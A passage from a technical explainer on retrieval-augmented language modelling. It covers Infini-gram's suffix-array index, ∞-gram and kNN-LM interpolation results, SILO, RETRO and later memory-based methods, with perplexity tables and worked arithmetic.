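Its main component is the last column of the table above, which lists the token before each suffix: "ate", "mat", "cat", "the", "the", "the", "sat" and so on. The three occurrences of "the" that precede a noun are together because the order of the rows groups similar continuations, which often have the same token before them. Such repetition compresses well. The column, known as the Burrows–Wheeler transform, is also enough to rebuild the whole corpus, so the index needs no other copy.

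The search runs backwards, from the last token of the sequence to the first. To count "the cat":

1. The program looks up where the suffixes that begin with "cat" are. A short list of the starting row for each token puts them in rows 4 and 5.
2. It checks the last column in those rows and finds "the" in both. Counting from the top of the column, these are the first and second occurrences of "the".
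3. The suffixes that begin with "the" are in rows 9 to 11. They are in the same order as the occurrences of "the" in the last column, because both orders depend on what comes after "the". The first and second are therefore rows 9 and 10, so "the cat" occurs twice.

If the program then looks for "and the cat", it checks the last column in rows 9 and 10. It finds a full stop and the start of the text, not "and", so it stops with a count of zero. Because the search extends the match to the left until no matches remain, one pass finds the longest ending of a context that occurs in the corpus, which an ∞-gram model needs. Xu and colleagues used their index to count strings and retrieve documents, not to predict tokens.

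At each step, the program needs only the number of times a token occurs above a certain row of the column. It gets this number from a wavelet tree, a data structure that stores the column in compressed form, with shorter codes for more frequent symbols, so it never needs to unpack the column.

Reading the text around a match takes longer, because the index stores only one in every 32 of the suffix array's positions and has to work out the others. For example, suppose it has stored the position for row 9, which is token 8, but not for row 4. The token before row 4 is the first "the" in the column, which leads to row 9, so row 4 must start one token later, at token 9. These steps only go backwards through the text, so to read the token after a match, the program has to jump to a known position beyond the match and work back.

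Infini-gram mini applies the method to bytes (single characters, in ordinary English text) rather than tokens, so one index can serve models that split text differently. However, a search for "cat" also counts "catalogue" unless the user adds a space. The index is 44% the size of the text, but each search needs more disk reads than it would with an ordinary suffix array. Liu (2025), the lead developer of Infini-gram, reports in the dissertation *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* that the team has indexed 83 terabytes of text this way, most of it from web crawls made between January and July 2025.

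## How much does exact lookup lower perplexity?

In 2024 Liu and colleagues mixed the ∞-gram model's predictions with those of 14 neural networks, ranging from a GPT-2 with 117 million weights to a Llama 2 with 70 billion. Adding lookup lowered the perplexity of all 14 in the main tests. The largest model's perplexity fell by 15%, and a Llama 2 with 13 billion weights predicted better with lookup than the 70-billion version did without it.

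### How the tests worked

The test text came from the Pile, which mixes Wikipedia articles, program code, patents, court opinions, emails and much else. Liu and colleagues cut each test document into overlapping windows of at most 1,024 tokens, as earlier research had done. (Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens at once, so longer windows would probably have improved its own predictions somewhat.)

The experiments used two reference corpora. The first was the Pile's training documents, with 360 billion tokens. The second added RedPajama's 1.4 trillion, for a total of about 1.8 trillion. Documents that shared too much text with the test documents were removed from both before indexing.

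Liu and colleagues gave sparse estimates their own interpolation weight because those estimates predict the next token more reliably. In a sample of 50 held-out documents from each part of the Pile, the ∞-gram model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases. The share was 75% for sparse estimates, which made up more than half of the total, so it was at most about 19% for the others. A 5-gram model using counts from the same corpus reached 29% overall.

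### Two ways to state one result

With the larger corpus, the test perplexity of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 fell from 4.65 to 3.95. The plain percentage cut is 0.70 / 4.65, or 15%. Liu and colleagues instead report the gap closed, which takes into account that perplexity cannot go below 1:

gap closed = 1 − (new perplexity − 1) / (old perplexity − 1)

Perplexity falls from 4.65 to 3.95, a 15% cut. This closes 19% of the gap to the minimum perplexity of 1 (1 − 2.95 / 3.65). In bits per token, the loss falls from 2.22 to 1.98, or 11%. All three percentages describe the same improvement, and the share of the gap closed is always the largest. It differs most from the plain cut when perplexity is already low. For example, a drop from 2 to 1.9 is a 5% cut but closes 10% of the gap.

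| Network | Reference corpus (tokens) | Perplexity alone | With lookup | Gap closed | Plain cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million weights | 360 billion | 22.86 | 13.58 | 42% | 41% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 360 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% | 10% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1.8 trillion | 5.43 | 4.42 | 23% | 19% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% | 15% |

GPT-2 and GPT-J split text into the same tokens, but Llama 2 splits it differently, so its perplexities are not comparable with theirs.

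The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 with lookup reached a perplexity of 4.42, against 4.65 for the 70-billion version alone. The result depended on the size of the corpus. With only the Pile to search, the 13-billion version reached 4.76, which is worse than the 70-billion version alone. With 1.8 trillion tokens, even the 7-billion version reached 4.66, almost matching the 70-billion version. Measured by perplexity, lookup replaced a large share of the weights in these 2023 models, although mixing its predictions with the model's can make the generated text worse.

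Within a family of networks, the gain shrinks as the network grows. Lookup closed 42% of the gap for the smallest GPT-2 and 34% for the largest, which has 1.6 billion weights. With the larger corpus, it closed 24% for Llama 2 at 7 billion weights and 19% at 70 billion.

Between model families, training text affected the gain from lookup more than size did. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, is slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, yet lookup closed only 16% of its gap. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile itself, while GPT-2 was trained on other web text, so the corpus supplied GPT-2 with a lot of material that was not in its training data.

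GPT-J is more useful for judging what weights lose, because it had already trained on the corpus that the lookup searched. Lookup still closed 12% of its perplexity gap, which fits the evidence that training often fails to store things that appear only a few times.

Shorter matches over a smaller corpus may not help a network already trained on similar text. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), a study of text prediction for people who type in order to speak, tested a mixture of an n-gram model and a network of 350 million parameters. With the network as released, the best interpolation weight for the n-gram model was 0.12 on spoken text and 0.29 on written text. After the network was trained further on similar text, these weights fell to 0.04 and 0.03, and the mixture had the same perplexity as the network alone, 2.10.

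### When a lookup pays for itself

Both patterns follow from the mixing formula. Suppose λ is 0.3, the network gives the actual next token a probability of 0.1, and lookup puts all its probability on one token, as a sparse estimate does.

If lookup has the right token, the final probability is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, which saves log₂(0.37 / 0.1), or 1.89 bits. If lookup has the wrong token, the final probability is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which costs log₂(0.1 / 0.07), or 0.51 bits. Lookup breaks even when its hit rate h satisfies

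h × 1.89 = (1 − h) × 0.51

so h is about 0.21. On tokens like this one, lookup lowers perplexity if it is right more than about 21% of the time, and it can be wrong on nearly four tokens out of five without doing any harm.

At this λ a miss always costs 0.51 bits, so the hit rate needed depends on the network's own prediction:

| Network's probability for the actual token | Bits saved by a hit | Hit rate needed to break even |
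|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.94 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 92% |

At the top of this table, hit rates were easily high enough for lookup to help. Among the tokens that Llama 2 predicted worst, the ∞-gram model matched the text more than 20% of the time, and its sparse estimates did so about 50% of the time. A larger model has fewer such tokens and makes more of its predictions where lookup has to be right nine times out of ten, so the gains shrink as models within a family get larger.

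The same arithmetic explains the use of two interpolation weights. Suppose the network always gives the actual token probability 0.1, and lookup puts all its probability on one token, which is right a fraction h of the time. The best weight on lookup is then λ = (h − 0.1) / 0.9, which is 0.72 when lookup is right 75% of the time and 0.11 when it is right 20% of the time. A single weight would be too low for reliable lookups or too high for unreliable ones.

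### Where the 73% comes from

Liu and colleagues also report a perplexity reduction of up to 73%, far above anything in the table of results, for SILO, a set of networks with 1.3 billion weights each. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) proposed the design to manage the legal risk of using copyrighted or private text. The networks are trained only on text that is in the public domain or under a permissive licence. Everything else, such as recent books, news and medical notes, stays in a datastore that the model searches while it predicts.

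The developers can then delete text whose owner objects and trace a prediction to the documents behind it. Min and colleagues say this lowers the legal risk but does not remove it.

This design limits the weights to a narrow range of training text. The strictest SILO network trained only on public-domain text, a collection of 31 billion tokens. Legal documents made up 86% of it, and most of the rest was old books and scientific text. It contained no email. On emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile, this network had a perplexity of 15.71. When Liu and colleagues let it search the Pile's 360 billion tokens, including other Enron emails, its perplexity fell to 4.85. Pythia, a network of about the same size trained on the Pile, had a perplexity of 6.9 on the same emails without lookup.

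So the 73% was measured with a small network, on a kind of text it had never trained on, using a corpus full of that kind of text. The other SILO networks have the same number of weights and searched the same corpus, so comparing the networks shows how much the training text contributes. On Wikipedia articles, lookup closed 51% of the gap for the network trained only on public-domain text, 43% for one that had also trained on permissively licensed code and chat logs, and 24% for a third whose training text included Wikipedia.

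Min and colleagues had tested the design themselves with kNN-LM. They gave the network trained on public-domain and permissively licensed text a datastore for each of eight kinds of text that were mostly missing from its training. Its average perplexity fell from 19.0 to 12.0, compared with 11.3 for Pythia. They describe this as closing about 90% of the gap between SILO and Pythia. The same improvement closes 39% of the gap between SILO and a perplexity of 1, which is the gap Liu and colleagues measure.

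*SILO Language Models* also examines why SILO still trailed Pythia in some cases. It uses Pythia to replace either the network that makes the neural prediction or the one that produces the representations for searching. Replacing the prediction network accounted for most of the improvement. A datastore can supply a lot of missing material, but a network trained on little besides court cases and code still predicts poorly, and the mixture relies on that network's predictions whenever the search finds nothing useful.

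### Corpus size and the right kind of text

To test the effect of corpus size, Liu and colleagues halved the Pile repeatedly, down to 1/256 of its full size, or about 1.4 billion tokens. The gain for Llama 2 was roughly log-linear, growing by about the same amount with each doubling of the corpus. On grant abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health, however, lookup did not help until the corpus reached a certain size. Min and colleagues saw a similar log-linear trend with kNN-LM and datastores of up to about a billion tokens.

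Going from 360 billion to 1.8 trillion tokens, about 2.3 doublings, raised the share of the gap closed for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 from 12% to 19%, or about three percentage points per doubling. This estimate is crude because RedPajama changed the mixture of text as well as the amount. At that rate, three more points would take another 1.8 trillion tokens, and the next three would take 3.6 trillion more.

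Most of that text doesn't help predict any particular document. When Liu and colleagues searched only the part of the Pile that was the same type as the test text, such as other grant abstracts for a grant abstract, the gain was about the same as from searching the whole Pile. Fewer than 1% of the Pile's documents are grant abstracts. The log-linear trend therefore probably reflects the amount of relevant text, since shrinking the whole Pile also shrinks the relevant part.

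On this evidence, a specialist system could use a much smaller index. A general one has to store everything because nobody knows in advance what a user will write about, but the irrelevant text did no harm. The finding also limits what we can conclude from the perplexity results, because the Pile's test documents come from the same sources as its training documents, which is close to the best case for lookup. The gains were much smaller on Wikipedia articles written after the corpora were collected.

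### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on a large model from 2025 or 2026. Liu's 2025 dissertation includes the work, but its results on corpus size still come from Llama 2. The gain on a current model could be considerably smaller, since better models leave fewer badly predicted tokens for lookup to correct. A larger corpus would increase the gain, but only slowly, following the log-linear trend.

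In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) came closest to repeating this experiment. They trained new networks with 60 million to 1 billion weights on Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and counted sequences of up to six tokens in the same corpus. In one test, they mixed the counts into the finished networks' predictions with a λ of 0.1, much as Liu and colleagues had. This improved the predictions less than their main method, which gives the network the counts as an extra input vector throughout training. A standard network needed 46% to 89% more training computation to predict as well as one with this extra input.

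Liu had tried a similar idea on a model with about a billion weights. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), Liu's blog post, explains that the ∞-gram model is accurate but over-confident, because so many of its estimates put all the probability on one token. A network that receives the estimate as input can learn when to ignore it, whereas a fixed λ gives every estimate the same weight.

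Magnusson and colleagues also found evidence that the kind of text matters. They built separate tables of counts from mathematical, biomedical and legal documents and gave them a quarter of the weight alongside the general table. This lowered the 1-billion-weight network's average loss on tests in all three fields without any further training. The mathematical table came from only 10.7 billion tokens.

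The networks in this experiment are far smaller than current commercial models, and the main table leaves out every context that occurs fewer than 265 times in the corpus, so it contains few rarely mentioned facts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what searching the full text would add to a large model today.

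## What does matching by similarity add to exact matching?

Exact matching misses paraphrases, so a corpus that contains "Australia's capital city is Canberra" gives the ∞-gram model little help with a passage that ends "The capital of Australia is". kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model) can match the two because it compares their vectors. Khandelwal and colleagues designed it in 2019 to test the hypothesis that neural networks are better at judging whether two contexts are similar than at predicting the next word.

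### Storing contexts and taking a vote

The network processes the reference corpus once, much as it does in training, but its weights stay fixed. At every token, the program stores a vector from inside the network that represents the text so far, along with the token that came next. In the 2019 experiments, WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, therefore produced a datastore of 103 million entries, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers.

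To predict a token, the network turns the current context into a vector in the same way, and the program finds the k stored vectors closest to it (Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024). Each of these neighbours votes for the token stored with it, and closer neighbours have more weight:

lookup probability of a token = (sum of e^(−d) over the neighbours followed by that token) / (sum of e^(−d) over all k neighbours)

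Here d is the squared distance between the neighbour's vector and the current one, which is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. With k = 3 and invented distances, the Australian example might look like this:

| Stored context | Next token | d | e^(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's capital city is | Canberra | 1.0 | 0.368 |
| Australia's largest city is | Sydney | 1.5 | 0.223 |
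| Australia's seat of government is | Canberra | 2.0 | 0.135 |

The three weights add up to 0.726. "Canberra" gets (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.726, or 0.69, and "Sydney" gets 0.31. Every other token gets zero, so kNN-LM must be combined with a neural network, for the same reason that the ∞-gram model must. If the network alone gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40, mixing in the retrieved distribution with a weight λ of 0.25 raises it to 0.47.

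Later versions divide every distance by a constant, the temperature, before calculating the weights. A high temperature makes the neighbours' weights more equal. At a temperature of 10, "Canberra" gets 0.67, almost exactly the two-thirds it would get if all three neighbours counted equally. A very low temperature gives the closest neighbour nearly all the weight.

A real example from Khandelwal and colleagues shows what the distances contribute. The passage describes a rugby team, the first from New Zealand to perform a haka, and stops after "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development". The network gave it a probability of 0.124 and lookup gave it 0.998, nearly all of which came from one stored sentence about the same team's captain, who "had a lasting impact on the" development of something. Of the four neighbours that the paper prints, the one with the longest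 exact match, "a significant impact on the", came from a passage about a series of games. The search gave it a weight of less than one in a million. (It also happened to be followed by "development", so an exact match would have produced the right word by luck.)

Comparing the current vector with 103 million others would take too long. The search program, FAISS, sorts the stored vectors into 4,096 clusters beforehand and searches only the 32 clusters nearest the current vector. It also uses compressed copies of the vectors. The search is therefore approximate and sometimes misses a true neighbour.

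The choice of vector also matters, since a transformer computes many vectors for each context, layer by layer. Without lookup, the 2019 network had a perplexity of 17.96 on validation text. Storing the network's final output vectors lowered the perplexity only to 17.07, while storing vectors from just before the last layer's final step lowered it to 16.06.

### Gains without any new text

On the WikiText-103 test set, kNN-LM lowered the perplexity of a network with 247 million weights from 18.65 to 16.12, which closes 14% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The datastore contained only the text the network had trained on. With the same setup on a collection of books, perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89.

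Khandelwal and colleagues also tried mixing in an n-gram model built from the same 103 million tokens. It improved validation perplexity by only about 0.2, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM, which matches by similarity.

Exact matching does much better with more text. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier n-gram experiments used a corpus of about 100 million tokens, while their own ∞-gram model searched 360 billion or more. They compare it with kNN-LM on the SILO networks, which were trained almost entirely on legally unproblematic text. For one such network, tested on Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 20.02 to 14.5, and the ∞-gram model lowered it to 11.84. The ∞-gram model also did better on emails and grant abstracts. But it searched between 300 and 8,000 times as much text as kNN-LM, whose datastores held 45 million to 1.2 billion tokens. The comparison shows that a huge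 corpus can make up for cruder matching, but not which method would do better on equal amounts of text. Evidence from 2019 suggests kNN-LM would. However, kNN-LM is harder to scale because it stores a whole vector for each token, while Infini-gram stores seven bytes.

### Searching 3 billion tokens instead of training on them

The experiment most relevant to replacing weights used English Wikipedia (2.87 billion tokens) and a random subset of its articles (100 million tokens). All the networks had the same design and 247 million weights each.

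| Network trained on | Datastore | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | none | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | none | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

The network trained on the small subset that searched the rest predicted better than the network trained on everything. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat full training, and perplexity was still falling at 3 billion. The best value of λ also rose as the datastore grew.

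The result is weaker evidence for substitution than it looks, because the trained network was easy to beat. It received 572,000 training updates, only twice as many as the original design used on a corpus of about 100 million tokens, although the text was almost 30 times longer. If the updates were the same size, the network processed each passage about a fourteenth as often. Khandelwal and colleagues did tune the number of updates on validation text, and doubling it helped only slightly, which suggests that the network was also too small for the corpus. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, its 247 million weights hold about 60 to 110 megabytes, while 3 billion tokens take up several gigabytes. Developers with that much text would normally train a larger network, but the experiment did not include one. It also did not include a network that both trained on the 3 billion tokens and searched them,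 which would have shown how much training still adds once lookup is available.

The test articles also came from Wikipedia, like the datastore, and encyclopedia articles on related subjects often contain nearly identical sentences.

When Khandelwal and colleagues changed the type of text, training on the new type worked much better than retrieving from it. A network trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Searching a datastore of other books lowered this to 20.47, with the best λ rising to 0.65, but a network trained on those books reached 11.89.

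*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test with better-trained networks. It used four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web text that excluded Wikipedia. The researchers tested each size in two ways, using kNN-LM to search the training part of WikiText-103 and continuing the network's training on that same text.

| GPT-2 weights | Perplexity alone | With kNN-LM | After continued training |
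|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 24.89 | 15.62 | 14.76 |
| 345 million | 18.29 | 12.95 | 12.78 |
| 774 million | 15.80 | 12.21 | 11.10 |
| 1.5 billion | 14.39 | 11.30 | 10.16 |

Continued training did better at every network size, and its lead was larger for the two bigger networks than for the two smaller ones. This reverses the 2019 result, and the amount of text probably explains most of the difference. The computing budget allowed even the largest GPT-2 to process this corpus four or five times, so it had a fair chance to learn the text.

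Cao and colleagues may have underrated lookup somewhat. They kept λ at 0.25 although the networks were unfamiliar with Wikipedia, and Khandelwal and colleagues had needed 0.65 in that situation. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tuned the temperature and got 10.74 from the 1.5-billion-weight network, closer to 10.16 but still worse. Continued training, unlike lookup, sharply lowered the networks' scores on some unrelated tasks.

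So searching a corpus can beat training on it when a network is too small, or trains too briefly, to absorb the text. The evidence favours training when the network can be trained on the text for several passes.

### Why lookup helps with text the network already knows

The gain on WikiText-103 is puzzling because the datastore contained only text the model had already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that a transformer is very good at placing similar contexts close together and has enough weights to memorize its training text, but that memorizing damages its representation of similarity. In their account, a datastore lets the model use specific training examples without causing that damage.

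To test this, they trained a network of the same design without dropout, which discourages memorizing by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. The network eventually predicted its training text perfectly, but its best perplexity on validation text was 28.59, worse than the normal network's 17.96. Mixing its predictions into the normal network's, as kNN-LM does with lookup, improved perplexity by only 0.1. The network could store the training text in its weights, but doing so did not improve predictions as much as the datastore did.

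Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, looked for other explanations. They noted that kNN-LM resembles the last step of an ordinary language model, which compares the current context vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives the closest tokens the highest probabilities. kNN-LM does the same with a far longer list, its datastore. Their vocabulary had 33,000 tokens and their datastore had nearly 150 million entries, or several thousand per token on average. The lookup uses more vectors than the normal last step, takes them from a different layer, measures closeness differently and ignores all but the nearest. Each of these differences can be changed separately.

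A network with 268 million weights had a perplexity of 21.75, and lookup over its own training text lowered this to about 19.1. A second version replaced the datastore with an ordinary output layer, with one vector per token, trained on the same earlier-layer vectors that the lookup had used. Mixing this layer's predictions with the network's normal ones gave a perplexity of 20.35 without storing or searching any text. About 55% of the gain from lookup therefore came from combining predictions based on two different layers of the same network.

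Surprisingly, the approximate search also helped. Perplexity worsened from 19.17 to 19.74 when exact neighbours and distances replaced FAISS's approximations. Xu and colleagues suggest that a little imprecision keeps the lookup from relying too heavily on text that the network has already fitted. Longer words, and words that appear in many different contexts, benefited most. Temperature also mattered, changing perplexity by up to 3.7% in some settings. This had gone unnoticed because the original paper had, in effect, used a temperature of 1, which was close to the best value for its setup.

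Many other hypotheses failed:

- **Memorizing.** Xu and colleagues continued training a copy of the network until it fitted the training text almost perfectly. Alone, it had a perplexity of 1,703 on new text, and mixing it in changed the total from 21.75 to 21.73. This agrees with the 2019 experiment.
- **A larger output step.** Giving each token up to nine vectors instead of one brought no consistent gain. Extra vectors for frequent or difficult words did not help either.
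- **Concentrating probability.** Lookup gives most of the vocabulary zero. Cutting the network's own predictions down to its top candidates and mixing them back in achieved nothing.
- **Unreachable words.** In theory, the geometry of the output step can prevent some words from ever being the top prediction, and lookup could rescue them. Xu and colleagues checked the vectors and found no such words.
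- **Softer training targets.** A new network trained to reproduce the old one's probabilities, rather than the single correct token, did not improve the mixture.

Mixing in a second network with the same design but a different random starting point lowered the perplexity to 18.94, slightly below the result with lookup. Some of kNN-LM's gain may therefore come from averaging two predictions. But lookup also contributes something that another network does not, since three networks plus lookup did better than four networks.

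Only the stored contexts can explain a little under half of the gain in these experiments. Perplexity kept falling almost in proportion to the share of the datastore in use, and no trained substitute matched this. These experiments used a datastore made from the network's own training text. In the 2019 experiment, where most of the datastore was new to the network, lookup closed 32% of the gap rather than 14%. The extra presumably came from knowledge in the text, since the two-layer effect was available in both cases.

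Xu and colleagues also found that lookup helps less as networks grow. For pretrained GPT-2 models, it cut perplexity by 2.29 points at 117 million weights, 1.18 at 345 million and 0.80 at 774 million. Liu and colleagues later saw the same pattern with exact matching.

### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues read examples in which lookup did much better than the network and concluded that lookup helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts. If so, lookup would supply what weights tend to lose. Nishida and colleagues tested the conclusion by counting instead of choosing examples.

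The WikiText-103 test set has few rare words, so a new split was made with more of them. On the original test set, kNN-LM lowered the perplexity of the largest GPT-2 from 14.37 to 10.74, closing 27% of the gap to the minimum possible perplexity of 1. On the new split, it lowered perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, closing 10% of the gap. The new split also shares less text with the datastore, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to rare words and how much to the lower overlap.

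For tokens that occurred more than about 100,000 times in the datastore, lookup's average probability was at least as high as the network's. For less common tokens it was lower, and the gap was largest for tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. Lookup gave "Song", which occurred 67,141 times, a probability of 0.525, while the network gave it 0.421. "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times, and lookup gave it 0.029 while the network gave it 0.320. Changing the temperature or the number of neighbours did not reverse the pattern.

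For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the search failed more than half the time, in that none of the 1,024 neighbours it retrieved had the right token. Nishida and colleagues found that the stored contexts of a rare token tend to lie far apart, with contexts for other tokens in between, and that compression distorts the vectors of rare tokens more than those of common ones. A vector that captures the general meaning of a passage places it near many others on the same subject, most of which continue with common words.

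This weakens the case for kNN-LM as a store of rare facts but does not settle the question. An obscure date or an obscure person's job usually consists of common tokens, so results for rare tokens may not apply to rare facts. Nishida and colleagues also averaged probabilities directly, while perplexity is sensitive to very small ones, so large increases in a few very small probabilities could matter more than their averages suggest. Lookup did retrieve an uncommon fact in the "Carmen" example, but the systematic evidence shows that similarity search is least reliable where the weights are also least reliable.

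### Training a network to imitate the search

If much of the gain does not depend on the stored text, a network might be able to reproduce it without a search. Cao and colleagues built a datastore from WikiText-103, recorded the lookup's predictions at each position, and trained a network of 124 million weights to match them. Mixing this network with GPT-2 in place of the lookup lowered perplexity to 13.36 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 10.93 for the largest. It beat kNN-LM at all four model sizes and beat continued training at the two smaller ones. The comparison with kNN-LM is uneven because the network learned from the datastore of a large GPT-2 that had trained further on Wikipedia, while the plain lookup baseline was not described as having that advantage.

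*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to networks with 7 billion weights and a Wikipedia corpus of 5 billion tokens. Its imitating network, with 1 billion weights, improved answers to factual questions much more than kNN-LM, which barely changed them.

Like the original method, the imitating network makes its predictions without reference to the main network's, and the two are combined only in the final mixture. *From Lookups to Lessons* shows how this can do harm. If the memory puts all its probability on one token and λ is above one half, that token wins even when the main network is confident of a different, correct one. Protecting confident answers therefore requires a small λ, which limits how much the memory can correct. The paper instead trains its added weights on the combined prediction, so they learn only the changes that the main network needs. As a teacher,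 it replaces the kNN lookup with the predictions the main network makes when it has retrieved passages to read. On five sets of questions, the new method corrected 11% more of the main network's errors than MLP Memory and spoiled 21% fewer of its correct answers, although the average score rose only from 32.8 to 34.5.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) uses kNN-LM mainly as a slow baseline. Its kNN-LM datastore holds 50 million entries, half as many as the WikiText-103 datastore of 2019, and cut a 7-billion-parameter model's output from 53 tokens a second to 9. The paper reports kNN-LM's speed and storage but leaves it out of the table of question-answering results. The paper's own system trains two memories from kNN lookups. With the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, one memory lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10.45 to 9.58 with a fixed mixing weight. A small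 network that chose the mixing weight for each token did no better with that memory alone, at 9.61, but reached 9.37 with both.

These systems move the lookup's knowledge back into weights, so they can no longer gain a fact by adding a document. Lu and colleagues therefore keep a separate searchable list of questions and answers for facts that change. After they added 200 facts that the models had got wrong, the models, without retraining, correctly answered nearly all the questions about them when asked in the same words. Lu and colleagues did not test rephrased questions in that experiment, although recognizing a rephrasing was the original reason for matching by similarity.

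## Can a small model that reads retrieved text match a much larger one?

kNN-LM and the ∞-gram model only mix their predictions with the network's. A network could instead read the retrieved text while it is still working out its own prediction. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built such a model at DeepMind and named it RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer. With 7.5 billion weights, it predicted most kinds of test text better than models with 178 billion and 280 billion. Later work has reproduced a gain in perplexity, but a smaller one, and has found much less improvement on tasks.

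### How RETRO reads

RETRO's reference corpus holds web pages in ten languages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and program code. RETRO splits the corpus into chunks of 64 tokens, and BERT, a network that turns text into vectors, computes one vector for each chunk. The database stores each vector with its chunk and the 64 tokens that followed the chunk in the original document. Because it stores one vector per chunk, RETRO needs far fewer than kNN-LM, which stores one per token. RETRO's largest database covers 1.75 trillion tokens with about 28 billion entries.

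Prediction then works as follows:

1. The program also cuts the current text into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. When a chunk is complete, BERT turns it into a vector, and the program finds the stored chunks whose vectors are closest. Each result is a passage of 128 tokens, made up of the similar chunk and its continuation.
3. An encoder, a small transformer with two layers, reads each passage. It also receives the main network's vectors for the current chunk, so what it extracts from a passage depends on the text at hand.
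4. The main network predicts the next chunk token by token. Several of its layers draw on the encoded passages through an operation called cross-attention.

Cross-attention computes

output = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

Here h is the network's vector at the current position, and Y is a table with one row for each retrieved token. K, Q and V are learned matrices. The part in brackets gives each retrieved token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of what the retrieved tokens contain, and the network adds it to h.

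In one demonstration, Borgeaud and colleagues gave the model the opening lines of *Hamlet*. The search returned two copies of the scene, each including the next lines, and the model continued the play correctly. Without retrieval, the model invented dialogue and kept repeating "Approach me not".

In a test with a smaller model, the continuations alone gave 56% of the full gain, while passages cut down to the similar chunk gave 22%.

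### Reading compared with mixing

In kNN-LM, each neighbour's weight adds directly to the probability of a token. RETRO instead puts the weighted average into a vector that the remaining layers process further, so the network can learn to copy a passage, take one name from it, or ignore it.

The network can use retrieved text without copying it outright. For an article about *Great Circle*, a novel published in May 2021, the search returned passages mentioning the magazine *Publishers Weekly* in discussions of how other books were received. These passages made the network considerably better at predicting the magazine's name in the part of the article about the novel's reviews.

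This flexibility helped little when both methods searched the same text. Borgeaud and colleagues tested them on WikiText-103, using the same trained network and a database of 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The network alone had a perplexity of 22.96, which kNN-LM lowered to 19.54 and RETRO to 18.97. But RETRO needed only 60 million database entries, compared with 4 billion for kNN-LM, and this allowed it to search trillions of tokens.

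### A gain worth ten times the weights

Borgeaud and colleagues trained four ordinary language models and a RETRO version of each, which added an encoder and cross-attention to read the retrieved text. These additions made the smallest model 30% larger and the largest 8% larger. Every model trained on 419 billion tokens. During training, the RETRO models retrieved two passages for each chunk of text from a database of 600 billion tokens. In the tests, they searched the full database of 1.75 trillion tokens, and the largest model kept improving as the number of passages per chunk rose to 40.

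The table gives the results in bits per byte on held-out web pages from C4, where lower is better.

| Weights without lookup | Bits per byte | Weights with lookup | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million | 0.98 | 172 million | 0.82 |
| 368 million | 0.92 | 425 million | 0.77 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.84 | 1.5 billion | 0.71 |
| 7.0 billion | 0.78 | 7.5 billion | 0.66 |

The RETRO model with 172 million weights did slightly better than the ordinary network with 1.3 billion, and the one with 425 million did slightly better than the ordinary network with 7 billion. Borgeaud and colleagues compare the gain to having about 10 times as many weights. RETRO's improvement was 15% to 16% at every size, whereas the gains from kNN-LM and the ∞-gram model shrink as networks in the same family grow.

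The factor of 10 applies to these web pages and to the full database. With 4 billion tokens to search, the largest model gained nothing measurable. With 900 billion it reached 0.71, and the last doubling of the database produced about two-fifths of the total gain. On 23 Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the team had collected its corpus, lookup lowered the largest model's score from 0.65 to 0.61. On those articles, lookup helped less than a fivefold increase in weights at every size where the results allow a comparison. The gain also depends on how much of the test text the corpus already contains. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt RETRO on a small scale and traced almost all of the gain to tokens that the retrieved passages shared with the test text.

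### What "25× fewer parameters" rests on

The paper's best-known claim is that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3 (175 billion weights) and Jurassic-1 (178 billion) with 25 times fewer weights. The evidence is a comparison on 16 parts of the Pile, in which RETRO had the best score on nine, ahead of GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's own Gopher, which has 280 billion weights.

The table shows some of the scores in bits per byte, with averages calculated from all 16.

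| Text | 7B without lookup | RETRO 7.5B | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.645 | 0.358 | 0.367 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 1.163 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
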